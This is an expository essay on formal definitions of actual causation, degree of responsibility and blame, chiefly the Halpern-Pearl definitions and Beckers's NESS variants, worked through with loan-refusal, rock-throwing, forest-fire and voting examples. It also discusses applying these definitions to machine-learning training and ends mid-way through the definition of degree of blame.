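# Causation, Responsibility and Blame for What Machine Learning Systems Do: The Formal Accounts

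## Causal models and the but-for test

Suppose a lender's trained model gives an application a low score, the lender refuses the loan, and the applicant asks what caused the refusal and who is responsible for it. Computer scientists and philosophers, most prominently Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, have written mathematical definitions for answering such questions. Each definition is applied to a set of equations describing how a situation works, plus the facts of what happened. It determines whether one event caused another, how large a part each contributor had, or how much an agent is to blame, and anyone can check the answer by calculation. Halpern, Pearl and others tried the definitions out on small invented stories about rocks, votes and forest fires. Machine-learning systems are far larger than these examples, and how well the definitions apply to them is still partly an open question.

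US law requires a lender that turns down an applicant to give specific reasons. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's *Assurance of Discontinuance*, which settled a 2025 case against the student lender Earnest Operations, alleges that some of Earnest's notices gave wrong reasons or no specific ones. According to the office, employees picked reasons from a drop-down menu, and versions of that menu left out variables that the scoring models used, such as the average loan default rate at the applicant's college. Earnest also used a model to generate reasons automatically. When that model failed to produce one, an employee had to work out why the scoring model had declined the applicant, "without insight as to why". Earnest denies the allegations but agreed to pay $2.5 million. The Court of Justice of the European Union held in 2025 that someone subject to an automated decision may need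 to be told how far different personal data would have changed the result, and that handing over the algorithm does not count as an explanation.

The applicant's question combines three questions. The first is whether a missed payment on the credit file caused the refusal, and the answer is yes or no. The second is how large a part the missed payment played if other things also counted against the applicant, and the answer is a number. The third is whether anyone at the lender deserves blame, which depends on what they knew, or ought to have known, when they deployed the model. Halpern (2014), in *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame*, separates these questions with the case of a doctor whose treatment kills a patient. The treatment caused the death, and the doctor may well bear full responsibility for it, but blame is perhaps out of place if the doctor had no idea that the drug was dangerous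 for people with high blood pressure. "Responsibility" here is a technical term for causal share. *Responsibility and Blame*, by Chockler and Halpern, defines numerical measures of both responsibility and blame but deliberately leaves out intentions and the other actions open to the agent, so a high number on either scale is not a finding of moral guilt.

### A model small enough to solve by hand

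A causal model is a set of variables with an equation for each one, saying how its value depends on the others. The stock example of Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, is a forest fire with two possible sources, lightning and an arsonist's match. A loan refusal can have the same shape. Take four yes-or-no variables, with 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- P: the credit file records a missed payment.
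- I: the applicant's income is below a certain line.
- B: the model's score is below the cut-off.
- R: the lender refuses the loan.

These four variables are endogenous, meaning that the model's equations determine their values. Two exogenous variables, U₁ and U₂, take their values from outside the model and represent whatever in the applicant's life led to the missed payment and the low income. The equations are P = U₁, I = U₂, B = min(P, I) and R = B. The minimum of two yes-or-no values is 1 only when both are 1, so in this model the score is low only when the applicant has both a missed payment and a low income.

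The equals sign works like an assignment in a programming language, in that the right-hand side determines the left-hand side and never the reverse. For example, if a clerk refuses the loan out of spite, the refusal does not add a missed payment to the file.

A context is one complete setting of the exogenous variables. Suppose both are 1. Then P = 1 and I = 1, so B = min(1, 1) = 1 and R = 1, and the lender refuses. Working down the list always gives exactly one solution, because no variable depends on itself through a loop. (Most of the literature assumes this, and calls such models acyclic or recursive.)

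An intervention sets a variable to a chosen value by replacing its equation and leaving the other equations alone. To find out what would have happened with a clean credit file, strike out P = U₁, write P = 0, and solve again in the same context:

| Variable | Equation | As it happened | With P set to 0 | With B set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P, missed payment | U₁ | 1 | 0 (set) | 1 |
| I, low income | U₂ | 1 | 1 | 1 |
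| B, low score | min(P, I) | 1 | 0 | 0 (set) |
| R, refusal | B | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The fourth column supports a counterfactual, a statement about what would have happened had things been different. If there had been no missed payment on file, the lender would have granted the loan. In the last column, someone overrides the score by hand, and the lender grants the loan even though the file and the income stay the same. Interventions change only what lies downstream of them. Hitchcock (2021), in *Pearl on Actual Causation*, uses the philosopher David Lewis's term for this and says that counterfactuals do not "backtrack".

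People sometimes reason about what would have happened by supposing that an event was observed rather than forced. Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, take a student who skipped a revision class and failed the exam. Asking whether the student would have passed if forced to attend is different from asking whether the student would have passed if observed to attend, since a student who turns up unforced is probably different in other ways too. Likewise, observing a clean credit file might suggest a steadier income. The definitions that descend from Halpern and Pearl use the forced reading throughout.

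With these pieces the but-for test is easy to state. An event is a but-for cause of an outcome if both happened and the outcome would not have happened without the event. Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, gives the formal version. X = x is a but-for cause of the outcome φ, in a model M and context u, if X = x and φ both hold there and some other value x′ exists such that

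(M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′] ¬φ

The brackets hold the intervention, ¬ means "not", and ⊨ means that what follows is true in that model and context. The line therefore means that the outcome is false after an intervention sets X to x′. The missed payment passes the but-for test, as the table shows. The low income also passes, because setting I to 0 makes min(P, I) equal to 0 too. The refusal therefore has two but-for causes, and the test does not rank them. Courts use the same test to decide whether an act caused an injury, although it fails when either of two events would have been enough alone.

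The verdict holds only relative to the model, which someone has to choose. Halpern and Hitchcock (2011), in *Actual Causation and the Art of Modeling*, argue that the choice of variables is partly subjective. Once the modeler has chosen them, the world determines which equations are correct, because each equation predicts the result of an intervention that someone could in principle carry out. For example, a traffic engineer may say that the road design caused a serious car crash, while a sociologist may name the pub near the highway, and a model with suitable variables can support either answer.

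Halpern and Pearl regard this as a feature because people arguing about causes, in court or elsewhere, are very often arguing about which model fits. That seems right, but choosing the model gives the modeler a lot of power, since an event with no variable in the model cannot count as a cause. If the allegations are accurate, Earnest's menu had this defect, because it had no entry for an applicant's college and so employees could not give the college as a reason. Hitchcock requires at least that a model reproduce what actually happened and imply only true counterfactuals. Many models of one refusal could meet both conditions. For instance, a modeler could replace the variable B with thousands of variables for the numbers inside the scoring network.

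### Particular refusals and general claims

The equations used to define causes already carry causal information, which may look circular. Halpern and Hitchcock answer that the equations cover every possible intervention, regardless of what actually happened. For example, B = min(P, I) is just as true of an applicant who never missed a payment. Finding what caused this refusal also requires the context.

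The reply relies on an old distinction between general and particular causal claims. "Smoking causes lung cancer" is a general claim, while "David's thirty years of heavy smoking caused his cancer last year" is about one particular event. Philosophers call the relation asserted in the second claim actual causation. A general claim is not enough to establish a particular one. In the loan model, missed payments can cause refusals, but an applicant with a missed payment and a good income gets the loan. If the lender refuses that applicant for some unrelated reason, the missed payment did not cause the refusal. Halpern and Pearl take the general knowledge as given, as one would the equations of physics, and use it to work out the causes of single events, such as whether arson caused the fire of June 10, 2000.

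Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, repeat an example that shows how much the effect of a choice as a policy can differ from its effect in a particular case. Someone offers you $10,000 for correctly predicting a coin flip, and you guess heads and lose. As a policy, guessing heads is no better or worse than guessing tails, so the effect of the choice is zero. But given that you guessed heads and lost, guessing tails would have won you $10,000. Questions about responsibility are nearly always of the second kind, because they hold fixed what actually happened. They are harder to answer from data, and Wang and colleagues warn that the necessary assumptions are often untestable.

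Statisticians usually write such comparisons in the notation of potential outcomes, which Jerzy Neyman introduced for randomized experiments in 1923 and Donald Rubin extended to observational studies in 1974. Y(1) is the outcome a person would have with some treatment, Y(0) is the outcome the same person would have without it, and the effect on that person is Y(1) − Y(0). Only one of the two outcomes can be observed, so statisticians mostly settle for the average effect over a population. Suppose the treatment is a missed payment, the outcome is a refusal, and 30 of 100 applicants have low incomes. The effect is 1 for those 30 and 0 for the other 70, so the average is 0.3, although no single applicant has that effect. When a treatment and a yes-or-no outcome have both occurred, the treatment is a but-for cause exactly when Y(1) − Y(0) = 1. *Challenges in Statistics* (2025) notes that potential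 outcomes and structural equations (the equations of a causal model) are formally equivalent under some common assumptions.

### What training adds

The loan model treats the score as a simple rule. In practice it may come from a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic that turns an input (the figures on an application, the words of a prompt) into an output (a score, a next word). The network's parameters are the adjustable numbers in that arithmetic, and a large language model has billions of them. Developers do not pick them by hand. They start from more or less random values, run the network on a small batch of examples, and compute the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the desired ones. The gradient of the loss gives the direction in which changing the parameters would raise the loss fastest, and a gradient step moves them slightly the opposite way. In its plainest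 form the step is

θₖ₊₁ = θₖ − ηₖGₖ

where θₖ stands for all the parameters before step k, Gₖ for the gradient averaged over the batch, and ηₖ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A training run is a long sequence of these steps. Developers typically begin with pretraining on a very large and broad body of data, and then fine-tune the model on smaller sets chosen for a purpose, such as following instructions. Work after pretraining has grown in importance: Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on that year's International AI Safety Report, relates that improvements in capability increasingly come from it.

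The update rule has the form of a structural equation, with the new parameters on the left and the old parameters and the batch on the right. On paper, then, a training run is an acyclic causal model whose equations the developers know exactly. Its exogenous variables are the starting parameters and the training data, including their order. A developer could in principle obtain the missing Y(0) by rerunning the computation with one thing changed, which an epidemiologist cannot do.

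Applying the but-for test to a single loan score takes little compute. Applying it to a training run requires repeating every step after the change, and each later gradient will differ because the parameters feeding into it differ. Zhang, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Who Gets Credit or Blame?*, use Y(1) − Y(0) to ask how a model would behave if one stage of its training had not happened, and they look for estimates that avoid retraining. They observe that formal work on responsibility has mostly kept to small settings with outcomes that can be listed, such as two people throwing rocks at a bottle, and that applying it directly to training is hard. Someone must also decide which steps, examples and parameters should count as variables, and with so many contributors, removing any single one may change nothing.

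### From Hume to Halpern and Pearl

The but-for idea is much older than the equations. In 1748 David Hume wrote that, without the cause, the effect "never had existed". Lewis gave the idea a logic in 1973. He held that "if A had happened, B would have happened" is true when, of the possible worlds where A happens, B holds in those most like ours. Replacing one equation and keeping the rest is one way to compute such a world. Lewis also loosened the test by counting one event as a cause of another if a chain of events links them and each event in the chain depends on the one before.

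The geneticist Sewall Wright used structural equations in the 1920s, and social scientists later adopted them. Pearl, a computer scientist at UCLA, developed them into a general framework for reasoning about interventions. In his paper with Hitchcock, Halpern recalls Pearl telling him in about 1990 that the future was in causality.

Pearl published a definition of actual cause in 1998 and revised it in his book *Causality* in 2000. Halpern and Pearl published a joint definition in 2001. They changed it in the 2005 journal version, after Mark Hopkins and Pearl had found a case in which it gave a doubtful answer, and Halpern simplified it in 2015 after others had found further cases. Chockler and Halpern's definitions of degrees of responsibility and blame date from 2004, before the first of these changes. Halpern concedes that no one can argue convincingly that any such definition is the right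 one, and asks only that it be useful. He proves that whatever passes the but-for test is a cause under the 2001, 2005 and 2015 versions.

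## Two children throw rocks at a bottle: defining an actual cause

Some events that look like obvious causes fail the but-for test. In the standard example, from the philosopher Ned Hall, Suzy and Billy each throw a rock at a bottle. Suzy's rock gets there first and shatters it. Billy's throw is just as accurate, and his rock would have shattered the bottle a moment later if hers had not. Suzy's throw fails the test because the bottle would have broken without it. Billy's throw fails too, because Suzy's rock would still have hit. Neither throw counts as a cause under the test, although almost anyone would say Suzy's was.

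Philosophers call this preemption. One event causes the outcome and so stops a backup that would otherwise have caused it. In lending, for instance, an automatic filter might reject an application that a human reviewer would have rejected an hour later.

### Conditions AC1, AC2 and AC3

One possible repair is to suppose that Billy had not thrown. Whether the bottle broke would then have depended on Suzy's throw. But Billy's throw passes the same test if we suppose that Suzy had not thrown, so a definition has to limit which changes the test may make. In the 2015 version of the Halpern-Pearl (HP) definition, Halpern lets the test change the candidate cause, but otherwise it may only freeze variables at the values they actually had.

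The model needs five yes-or-no variables:

- ST and BT: Suzy throws, Billy throws. The context sets both to 1.
- SH: Suzy's rock hits the bottle. SH = ST.
- BH: Billy's rock hits the intact bottle. BH = min(BT, 1 − SH), so his rock hits only if he throws and hers does not hit.
- BS: the bottle shatters. BS = max(SH, BH).

Now take a model M, a context u, an outcome φ and a candidate cause X = x, where X may be one variable or several. X = x is an actual cause of φ if three conditions hold:

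- **AC1.** X = x and φ both happen: (M, u) ⊨ X = x and (M, u) ⊨ φ.
- **AC2.** There is a set W of variables, with actual values w, and some other value x′ for X, such that (M, u) ⊨ [X ← x′, W ← w] ¬φ.
- **AC3.** X is minimal: no smaller part of it satisfies AC1 and AC2.

AC2 is the but-for test with the variables in W held fixed. If W is empty, it is exactly the but-for test. AC3 excludes irrelevant parts from a cause. Without it, if dropping a match caused a fire, then dropping a match and sneezing would also count as a cause.

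| Variable | As it happened | ST set to 0 | ST set to 0, BH frozen | BT set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ST | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BT | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| SH | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| BH | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| BS | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Suzy's throw satisfies AC1, because ST = 1 and BS = 1. The third column shows that the but-for test fails, because Billy's rock hits the bottle if Suzy doesn't throw. For AC2, let W contain only BH, whose actual value is 0. Setting ST to 0 makes SH equal to 0 while BH stays at 0, so BS = max(0, 0) = 0. The bottle survives, so AC2 holds. AC3 holds because a single variable has no smaller part to test, so Suzy's throw meets all three conditions and is a cause.

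Billy's throw also satisfies AC1, but it fails AC2. Setting BT to 0 leaves SH at 1, so the bottle still shatters. Freezing other variables at their actual values makes no difference, because they keep those values when BT changes. AC3 rules out Billy's throw as part of a larger cause, such as the two throws together. The bottle stays intact only if SH becomes 0, which requires changing ST or SH, and changing either one satisfies AC2 without changing BT.

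The fourth column describes a strange situation in which Billy throws accurately and nothing is in the way, but his rock still does not hit. Halpern defends freezing BH on the grounds that it matches how people argue about the case. When asked why Suzy is the cause, they point out that her rock hit the bottle and Billy's did not.

### What the "hit" variables do

Without SH and BH, the model reduces to BS = max(ST, BT). When we test whether Suzy's throw is a cause, the only other variable we can freeze is BT. Its actual value is 1, so the bottle breaks whatever Suzy does. AC2 is satisfied only if we change both throws together. The cause is then "Suzy throws and Billy throws", and each throw is what Halpern calls part of a cause, so the two throws have the same status.

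The smaller model correctly predicts whether the bottle breaks for every combination of throws, just as the larger one does, but it has no variable for whose rock hit the bottle. Halpern and Hitchcock conclude that in a case of preemption the model needs some variable whose value depends on which event was the actual cause. They compare this variable to evidence that a lawyer might use in court, such as the bullet having entered from the left, to argue that A's shot killed the victim rather than B's.

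The variables also need the right values. Suppose a modeler uses one variable, H, which is 1 if Suzy's rock hits and 0 if Billy's does. The definition again fails to identify Suzy's throw as a cause, because H has no value for both rocks missing, the situation the test must consider. Halpern's 2014 survey considers letting BS take three values instead: unbroken, broken by Suzy's rock, and broken by Billy's. This gives the right answer, but Halpern says it "borders on cheating", since the modeler must already know the cause to assign the value.

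A skeptic could say that the equation for BH is a milder form of the same cheat, because it assumes Suzy's rock arrives first. Halpern replies that the verdict stays the same if the context determines who hits first, or if the modeler uses a separate variable for the bottle at each moment.

To test whether a model has enough variables, Halpern and Hitchcock suggest adding more and seeing whether the verdict changes. If it keeps changing, a lawyer could fairly attack any one of the models, but if it settles, that is a strong reason to accept it. They suspect that extra variables matter only when they create new routes of influence. The hit variables do this by adding a route from Suzy's throw through Billy's miss to the bottle, while adding a small brush fire between a match and a forest fire would not. They leave the exact conditions as an open problem.

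### Lightning and a match

Preemption is easy to confuse with overdetermination, in which two or more events each suffice for the outcome and neither stops the other from producing it. In the forest fire example, lightning strikes (L = 1) and an arsonist drops a match (MD = 1). Either alone would have started the fire, so the equation for the fire is FF = max(L, MD). This equation has the same form as the one in the rock model without hit variables, and here it seems right to treat the two events alike.

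Under the 2015 version, the lightning and the match together are the cause, and each is part of a cause. Under the 2001 and 2005 versions, each is a full cause. Halpern suggests that parts of causes in the 2015 version often correspond to what people ordinarily call causes. Unlike the older versions, the 2015 version also distinguishes this case from one where the wood is so wet that the fire needs both sources. In that case the equation becomes FF = min(L, MD), and each source is a full cause under every version.

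Adding one variable can undo the symmetry. Let N be 1 if there is a match and no lightning, so that N = min(MD, 1 − L), and let FF = max(L, N). The forest still burns in the same combinations of lightning and match, but the equations now have the same form as the rock-throwing ones, with N in place of BH. Because N can be frozen at its actual value of 0, the lightning is now a cause by itself, and the match is no longer part of any cause.

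Halpern accepts this result. In his view, a modeler who includes N shows that they care whether the fire was due to lightning. That seems too permissive, since an arsonist's lawyer could clear a client by adding a variable that records no new fact about the fire. Halpern and Hitchcock may block this move with their rule that different variables should not stand for logically related events, such as Martha saying hello and Martha saying hello loudly. If N means "a match and no lightning", then N = 1 and L = 1 contradict each other, and N should not be in the model. The rule allows BH, because both rocks could hit the bottle at once.

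### Three versions of AC2

The three versions share AC1 and AC3 in form but differ in AC2. In 2001, Halpern and Pearl let the test set other variables to values they did not actually have. For example, supposing that Billy did not throw makes Suzy's throw decisive. To prevent the same reasoning from counting Billy's throw as a cause, they added a second half to AC2. When the candidate cause is restored to its actual value, the outcome must still occur in the altered situation, even if any of the remaining variables are frozen at their actual values. Billy's throw fails this condition because the bottle survives if Suzy does not throw, Billy does, and BH is frozen at its actual value of 0.

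Hopkins and Pearl then found a case where the 2001 version was too permissive. A prisoner dies if A loads B's gun and B shoots, or if C loads his own gun and shoots, so D = max(min(A, B), C). In fact A loads, B does not shoot, and C shoots. The 2001 version counts A's loading as a cause of the death because, if B had shot and C had not, the prisoner would have died if and only if A had loaded the gun. The 2005 version tightened the second half of AC2 by requiring that the outcome also occur when only some of these changes are made. If only C's action is changed, neither B nor C shoots and the prisoner lives even though A loaded the gun, so A's loading is not a cause.

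More counterexamples followed, including one from the philosopher Brad Weslake. A lamp has three switches, each with positions −1, 0 and 1, and is on if at least two switches match. The first switch is at 1 and the other two are at −1, so the lamp is on because the other two match. Yet the 2005 version also counts the first switch's position as a cause, because if the second switch were at 1, the lamp would be on with the first switch at 1 and off with it at 0. The 2015 version allows other variables to be frozen only at their actual values, so the second switch has to stay at −1. Freezing variables at their actual values cannot change what actually happened, so the 2015 version also doesn't need the second half of AC2.

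| Case | 2001 | 2005 | 2015 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rocks, with hit variables | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw | Suzy's throw |
| Rocks, without hit variables | each throw | each throw | both throws together |
| Fire, either source enough | each source | each source | both sources together |
| Is A's loading a cause? | yes | no | no |
| Is the odd switch a cause? | yes | yes | no |

Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the 2015 version is a cause under the other two. The newest version is therefore the strictest, and it also takes less computation to apply.

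AC3 may be too strict about partial contributions. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose of poison and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could also have given half a dose or nothing, her dose is a cause by itself, because Bob would have lived had she given nothing. AC3 therefore excludes Jane's dose. But if Julie's only alternative was half a dose, changing her dose alone would not save Bob, because two halves would still kill him. Both doses would have to change, so Jane's becomes part of the cause. Whether Jane's dose counts therefore depends on what else Julie could have done, even though both women act the same way in each case.

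Even if Jane had given 99% of a lethal dose, she would still not be part of the cause as long as Julie could have given nothing. Dyrkolbotn concludes that a theory should count causal contributions, however small. In a 2015 paper, Halpern discusses a similar case, in which two companies pollute a river and one of them dumps enough to kill the fish by itself. He is unsure what the right answer is and suggests leaving such cases to degrees of responsibility and blame. That would only partly answer Dyrkolbotn, who objects that the yes-or-no verdict depends on something it should not.

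### Bogus prevention and normality

An assassin has poison but decides not to use it. A bodyguard, unaware of this, puts an antidote in the victim's coffee. The victim drinks the coffee and survives. Most people would say the antidote did not cause the survival, but under the 2001 and 2005 versions it did, because if the assassin had used the poison, survival would have depended on the antidote. Under the 2015 version, the antidote is only part of a cause, together with the assassin's decision not to use the poison.

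No adjustment to AC2 can fully fix this. Let A be 1 if the assassin does not poison the coffee, B be 1 if the bodyguard adds the antidote, and VS be 1 if the victim survives. Then VS = max(A, B), which has the same form as the forest-fire equation. Halpern and Hitchcock point out that a definition based only on the equations must therefore treat the antidote and the lightning alike. If the lightning is a cause and the antidote is not, something besides the equations must explain the difference.

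Halpern and Hitchcock propose using normality. Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, had already combined causal models with a theory of what is typical, to repair what he called a serious defect. Halpern and Hitchcock rank each world, meaning each complete assignment of values to the variables, with 0 for normal worlds and higher numbers for stranger ones. The test in AC2 may then use only worlds at least as normal as the actual one.

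The method works well for omissions. A hospital has 100 doctors, one of them is assigned to Billy, and nobody treats him. If the model has a variable for each doctor and ignores normality, all 100 failures to treat Billy are causes of his staying sick. Halpern and Hitchcock give the actual world rank 2. The world where the assigned doctor treats Billy has rank 1, so the test may use it, and that doctor's omission is a cause. A world where another doctor treats him has rank 3, so the test may not use it, and the other 99 omissions are not causes.

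For the antidote, however, the ranks in their paper do not produce the result it reports. Any world with either poison or antidote but not both has rank 1. The actual world, with only the antidote, is therefore as normal as the world required for the test, with only the poison. The test may use the poison-only world, so the antidote remains a cause. Halpern's 2014 survey avoids this problem with a more flexible ordering. The actual world is more normal in having no poison and less normal in having an antidote, so neither world is at least as normal as the other, and the test may not use the poison-only world.

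Normality gives the modeler even more freedom than the choice of variables. Halpern and Hitchcock admit that a modeler could defeat any causal claim by ranking the actual world as more normal than every world the test needs. They answer that psychology and law limit which rankings are reasonable. In one experiment they cite, a department allowed administrative assistants, but not professors, to take pens, and people were more willing to call it a cause when a professor took one. A seat belt that breaks in a crash might count as a cause of death if it fell short of the legal standard, but not if it met the standard and the crash was extreme.

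Appealing to normality may also exclude too much. In a second antidote story in Halpern's 2015 paper, the assassin poisons the coffee only because the bodyguard has added the antidote. If the poison is held fixed and the antidote removed, the victim dies, so the antidote is a cause of the victim's survival under all three versions of the definition. Halpern rejects this verdict because a world with the poison but no antidote contradicts the story and is therefore abnormal. But the world that makes Suzy a cause in the 2015 version also contradicts its story, since Billy throws accurately at an intact bottle and does not hit it. Anyone who rules out the first world needs a reason to allow the second.

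### The loaded gun again

The 2005 and 2015 versions both handle the original loader case. Beckers (2023), in *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems*, changes only C's behavior, so that C shoots only if B does not. The equations become C = 1 − B and D = max(min(A, B), C). As before, A loads B's gun, B does not shoot, C shoots, and the prisoner dies.

| Variable | As it happened | A set to 0 | B set to 1 | A set to 0, B set to 1 |
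|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, loads B's gun | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| B, shoots | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| C, shoots | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| D, prisoner dies | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

C's shot is a but-for cause, since without it the prisoner lives. A's loading is not a cause by itself. If A is set to 0, C still shoots and the prisoner dies, and freezing B or C at its actual value does not change that. B's holding fire is not a cause by itself either. If B shoots, C does not, but B's gun is loaded, so the prisoner still dies. He also dies if B shoots and C is frozen at 1.

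If both change, as in the last column, B fires an empty gun, C does not shoot, and the prisoner lives. AC2 therefore holds for "A loads and B does not shoot" with no variables frozen, and AC3 holds because neither part satisfies AC2 alone. So A's loading is part of a cause of the death, even though nobody fired the gun he loaded. By Halpern's theorem, A's loading is a full cause under the 2001 and 2005 versions. In the original case, the last column would have read 1, because C shot regardless of what B did.

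Beckers thinks this verdict is a mistake, since B's gun played no part in the death in either story. A defender of the HP definition could reply that "part of a cause" is weaker than "cause". The forest fire example weakens that reply, because the lightning and the match are also only parts of a cause there, and the 2015 version gives a sensible answer only if parts count as causes. A better reply might be that A's loading did make some difference, since it closed off one way the prisoner could have survived, though it is doubtful that this amounts to causing his death.

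### Necessary elements of sufficient sets

Beckers's alternative starts from a test that the legal scholar Richard Wright proposed in the 1980s. An event is a cause if it is a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of actual conditions that was enough for the outcome but would not have been enough without that event. Wright told Beckers that he is "fundamentally opposed to counterfactual analyses of causation" and skeptical of accounts built on structural equations. In *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation* (2020), Beckers argues that the two approaches are compatible, because a structural equation can express what Wright calls a causal law.

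In Beckers's version, a set of events is sufficient for Y = y if it guarantees Y = y whatever values the other variables take. X = x is a direct NESS cause of Y = y if it belongs to a sufficient set of events that all happened, and the rest of that set is not sufficient. X = x is a NESS cause of Y = y if a path of direct NESS causes leads from X = x to Y = y.

In the forest fire, lightning alone guarantees a fire and the empty set does not, so the lightning is a cause on its own, and so is the match. Suzy's throw is a NESS cause of her hit, and her hit is a NESS cause of the shattering. Billy's throw causes nothing, because his rock did not hit the bottle and Suzy's hit was enough to ensure that it didn't. In the loader variant, A's loading is not a cause, because the only sufficient set that needs it is "A loads and B shoots", and B did not shoot.

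A problem arises when Suzy does not throw and Billy's rock breaks the bottle. Her not throwing is a NESS cause of her rock not hitting. Her rock not hitting, together with Billy's throw, is enough for his rock to hit, which breaks the bottle. So Suzy's failure to throw counts as a cause of the bottle breaking. Beckers calls the same kind of conclusion absurd in a parallel example about two assassins.

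His remedy, counterfactual NESS, requires that X = x be a NESS cause of the outcome along some path, and that some other value of X would not have been a NESS cause of the same outcome along that path or any part of it. When Suzy does not throw, the path runs through ST, SH, BH and BS. If she had thrown, her throw would have been a NESS cause along ST, SH and BS, which is part of that path, so her not throwing is not a cause. When she does throw, the path is ST, SH and BS. Her not throwing would have been a NESS cause through BH, which is not on that path, so her throw is a cause.

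Counterfactual NESS handles the loader variant better than the HP definition does, but Halpern and Hitchcock's argument about equations still applies to it. The bodyguard's antidote is sufficient for survival by itself, as the lightning is for the fire, so the definition counts it as a cause. There is also a problem if Suzy has poor aim. We can add a variable SA for whether she is accurate, so that SH = min(ST, SA). If SA is 0 and she does not throw, her not throwing is still a NESS cause of the shattering. If she had thrown, she would have missed, and her throw would have caused nothing. This satisfies the added comparison, so her not throwing counts as a cause of the shattering.

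In a 2008 paper, Halpern found that his own NESS-style definition agreed with the HP definition under conditions that held in all of Halpern and Pearl's examples. The disagreements between NESS and HP therefore depend on cases outside those examples and on how one formalizes Wright's wording.

### Equations that allow more than one result

All of these definitions assume deterministic equations. Halpern's 2014 survey defends the assumption for its simplicity. If lightning only sometimes starts a fire, the modeler can let an exogenous variable stand for everything else that matters. *Actual Causation and Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Beckers 2025) drops the assumption and lets an equation return a set of possible values, such as {0, 1}, without assigning them probabilities. These models can allow one experiment to give two different results in the same context, whereas a deterministic modeler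 has to conclude that something went wrong in the setup or the observations.

He then defines actual causation by removing connections from a model. When he removes an arrow from one variable to another, the second variable's equation allows every value it could have given for any setting of the first. A removal is allowed only if it ends all influence between the two variables, direct or indirect. X = x is an actual cause of Y = y if, in the original model or one simplified this way, a different value of X might have led to a different value of Y.

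In the rock story, removing the arrow from BH (Billy's rock hits) to BS (the bottle shatters) gives a simpler model. In it, the bottle still shatters if Suzy's rock hits, but may or may not shatter if it doesn't. Without her throw the bottle might have survived, so her throw is a cause. Billy's throw is not a cause, because the bottle does not depend on it in the full model and every permitted simplification cuts the only route from his throw to the bottle.

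Beckers bases the definition on the purpose of causal claims rather than on intuitions about such stories. On his account, that purpose is to help people learn and communicate the structure of a model. Someone who is not sure of every detail of a model should take simpler versions of it seriously, and to claim actual causation is to say that a dependence holds in at least one of them. This is a better motivation than a list of verdicts, although Beckers still checks the verdicts. One of them revealed a flaw in another of his earlier definitions, which is closely related to counterfactual NESS. Under that definition, when Suzy does not throw, adding a variable for her accuracy was enough to make her not throwing a cause. The new definition avoids this, but it still uses only the equations, so it cannot distinguish the bodyguard's antidote from the lightning. Beckers leaves the extension to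 probabilities for later work.

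## An 11-0 vote and a firing squad: degrees of responsibility and blame

Mr. B beats Mr. G in an election by 11 votes to 0. None of the 11 votes is a but-for cause of the victory, because Mr. B would still have won 10-1 if any one voter had switched. If he had won 6-5 instead, each of the six votes for him would have been a but-for cause. The 2001 and 2005 HP definitions count every vote for Mr. B as a cause in both elections, even though one vote seems to matter more in a close election than in a landslide. Chockler and Halpern introduced the degree of responsibility to quantify this difference.

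### From five switched votes to one sixth

Anna is one of the 11 voters, all of whom chose Mr. B. If five of the others had voted for Mr. G, the count would have been 6-5 and Anna's vote would have decided the election. Four switches would not be enough, because the count would be 7-4 and Mr. B would still win 6-5 if Anna switched too. So five other votes must change before hers is decisive, and her degree of responsibility is 1/(5 + 1) = 1/6.

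In general, let k be the smallest number of other variables that must take values they did not actually have before the outcome depends on X = x. If X = x is a cause, then

degree of responsibility = 1/(k + 1)

and if X = x is not a cause, the degree is 0. A but-for cause needs no other changes, so k is 0 and the degree is 1. In the 6-5 election, each of Mr. B's voters therefore has degree 1, and each of Mr. G's has degree 0. In a 1001-0 election, each voter has degree 1/501.

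This calculation assumes votes that nobody cast, and the 2015 version does not allow that. But it can treat several votes as one candidate cause and change them together. Mr. B loses 5-6 if Anna and five others switch, but still wins 6-5 if only five people switch. Any six of the votes therefore form a cause, and AC3 rules out larger sets.

Alechina, Halpern and Logan (2017), in *Causality, Responsibility and Blame in Team Plans*, give the matching measure. They count the variables in a cause that includes the event, add any that the test has to freeze, and divide 1 by the smallest such total. Anna's total is six votes with nothing frozen, which again gives 1/6. They apply the measure to failed plans, such as a highway upgrade that misses its deadline. If a plan needs n tasks and nobody does any of them, each omission has a degree of responsibility of 1/n.

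The two measures can disagree when the test holds a variable at its actual value, as it does with Billy's miss in the rock-throwing case. Chockler and Halpern do not count this as a change, so Suzy's degree of responsibility is 1. Alechina and colleagues do count it, so hers is 1/2. Either number could be useful, since 1 reflects that only Suzy's rock hit the bottle and 1/2 reflects that there was a backup.

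The choice of HP version also matters. Halpern discusses a case of Livengood's in which candidate A beats candidate B 17-2 and a third candidate, C, gets no votes. Under the older versions, even the two votes for B are causes of A's victory. If eight of A's voters had moved to C, A would have led C 9-8, and a B voter who also moved to C would have produced a tie. The original measure therefore gives each B voter 1/9, almost as much as the 1/8 it gives each A voter. The result under the 2015 version seems clearly better. The B voters get 0, because eight of A's voters could have prevented the victory on their own by voting for B.

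### Ten marksmen and one live bullet

So far the votes and the voting rule have been known, but in Chockler and Halpern's firing squad, none of the ten marksmen knows whose rifle holds the one live bullet. The other nine rifles hold blanks. The marksmen, all excellent shots, fire at a prisoner, who dies. The live shot is a but-for cause of the death, so the marksman who fired it has degree of responsibility 1, and the other nine have degree 0.

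To find the degree of blame, take each situation the agent considered possible before acting, work out the agent's degree of responsibility in it, and average these numbers by probability:

degree of blame = Σ Pr(M, u) × dr(M, u)

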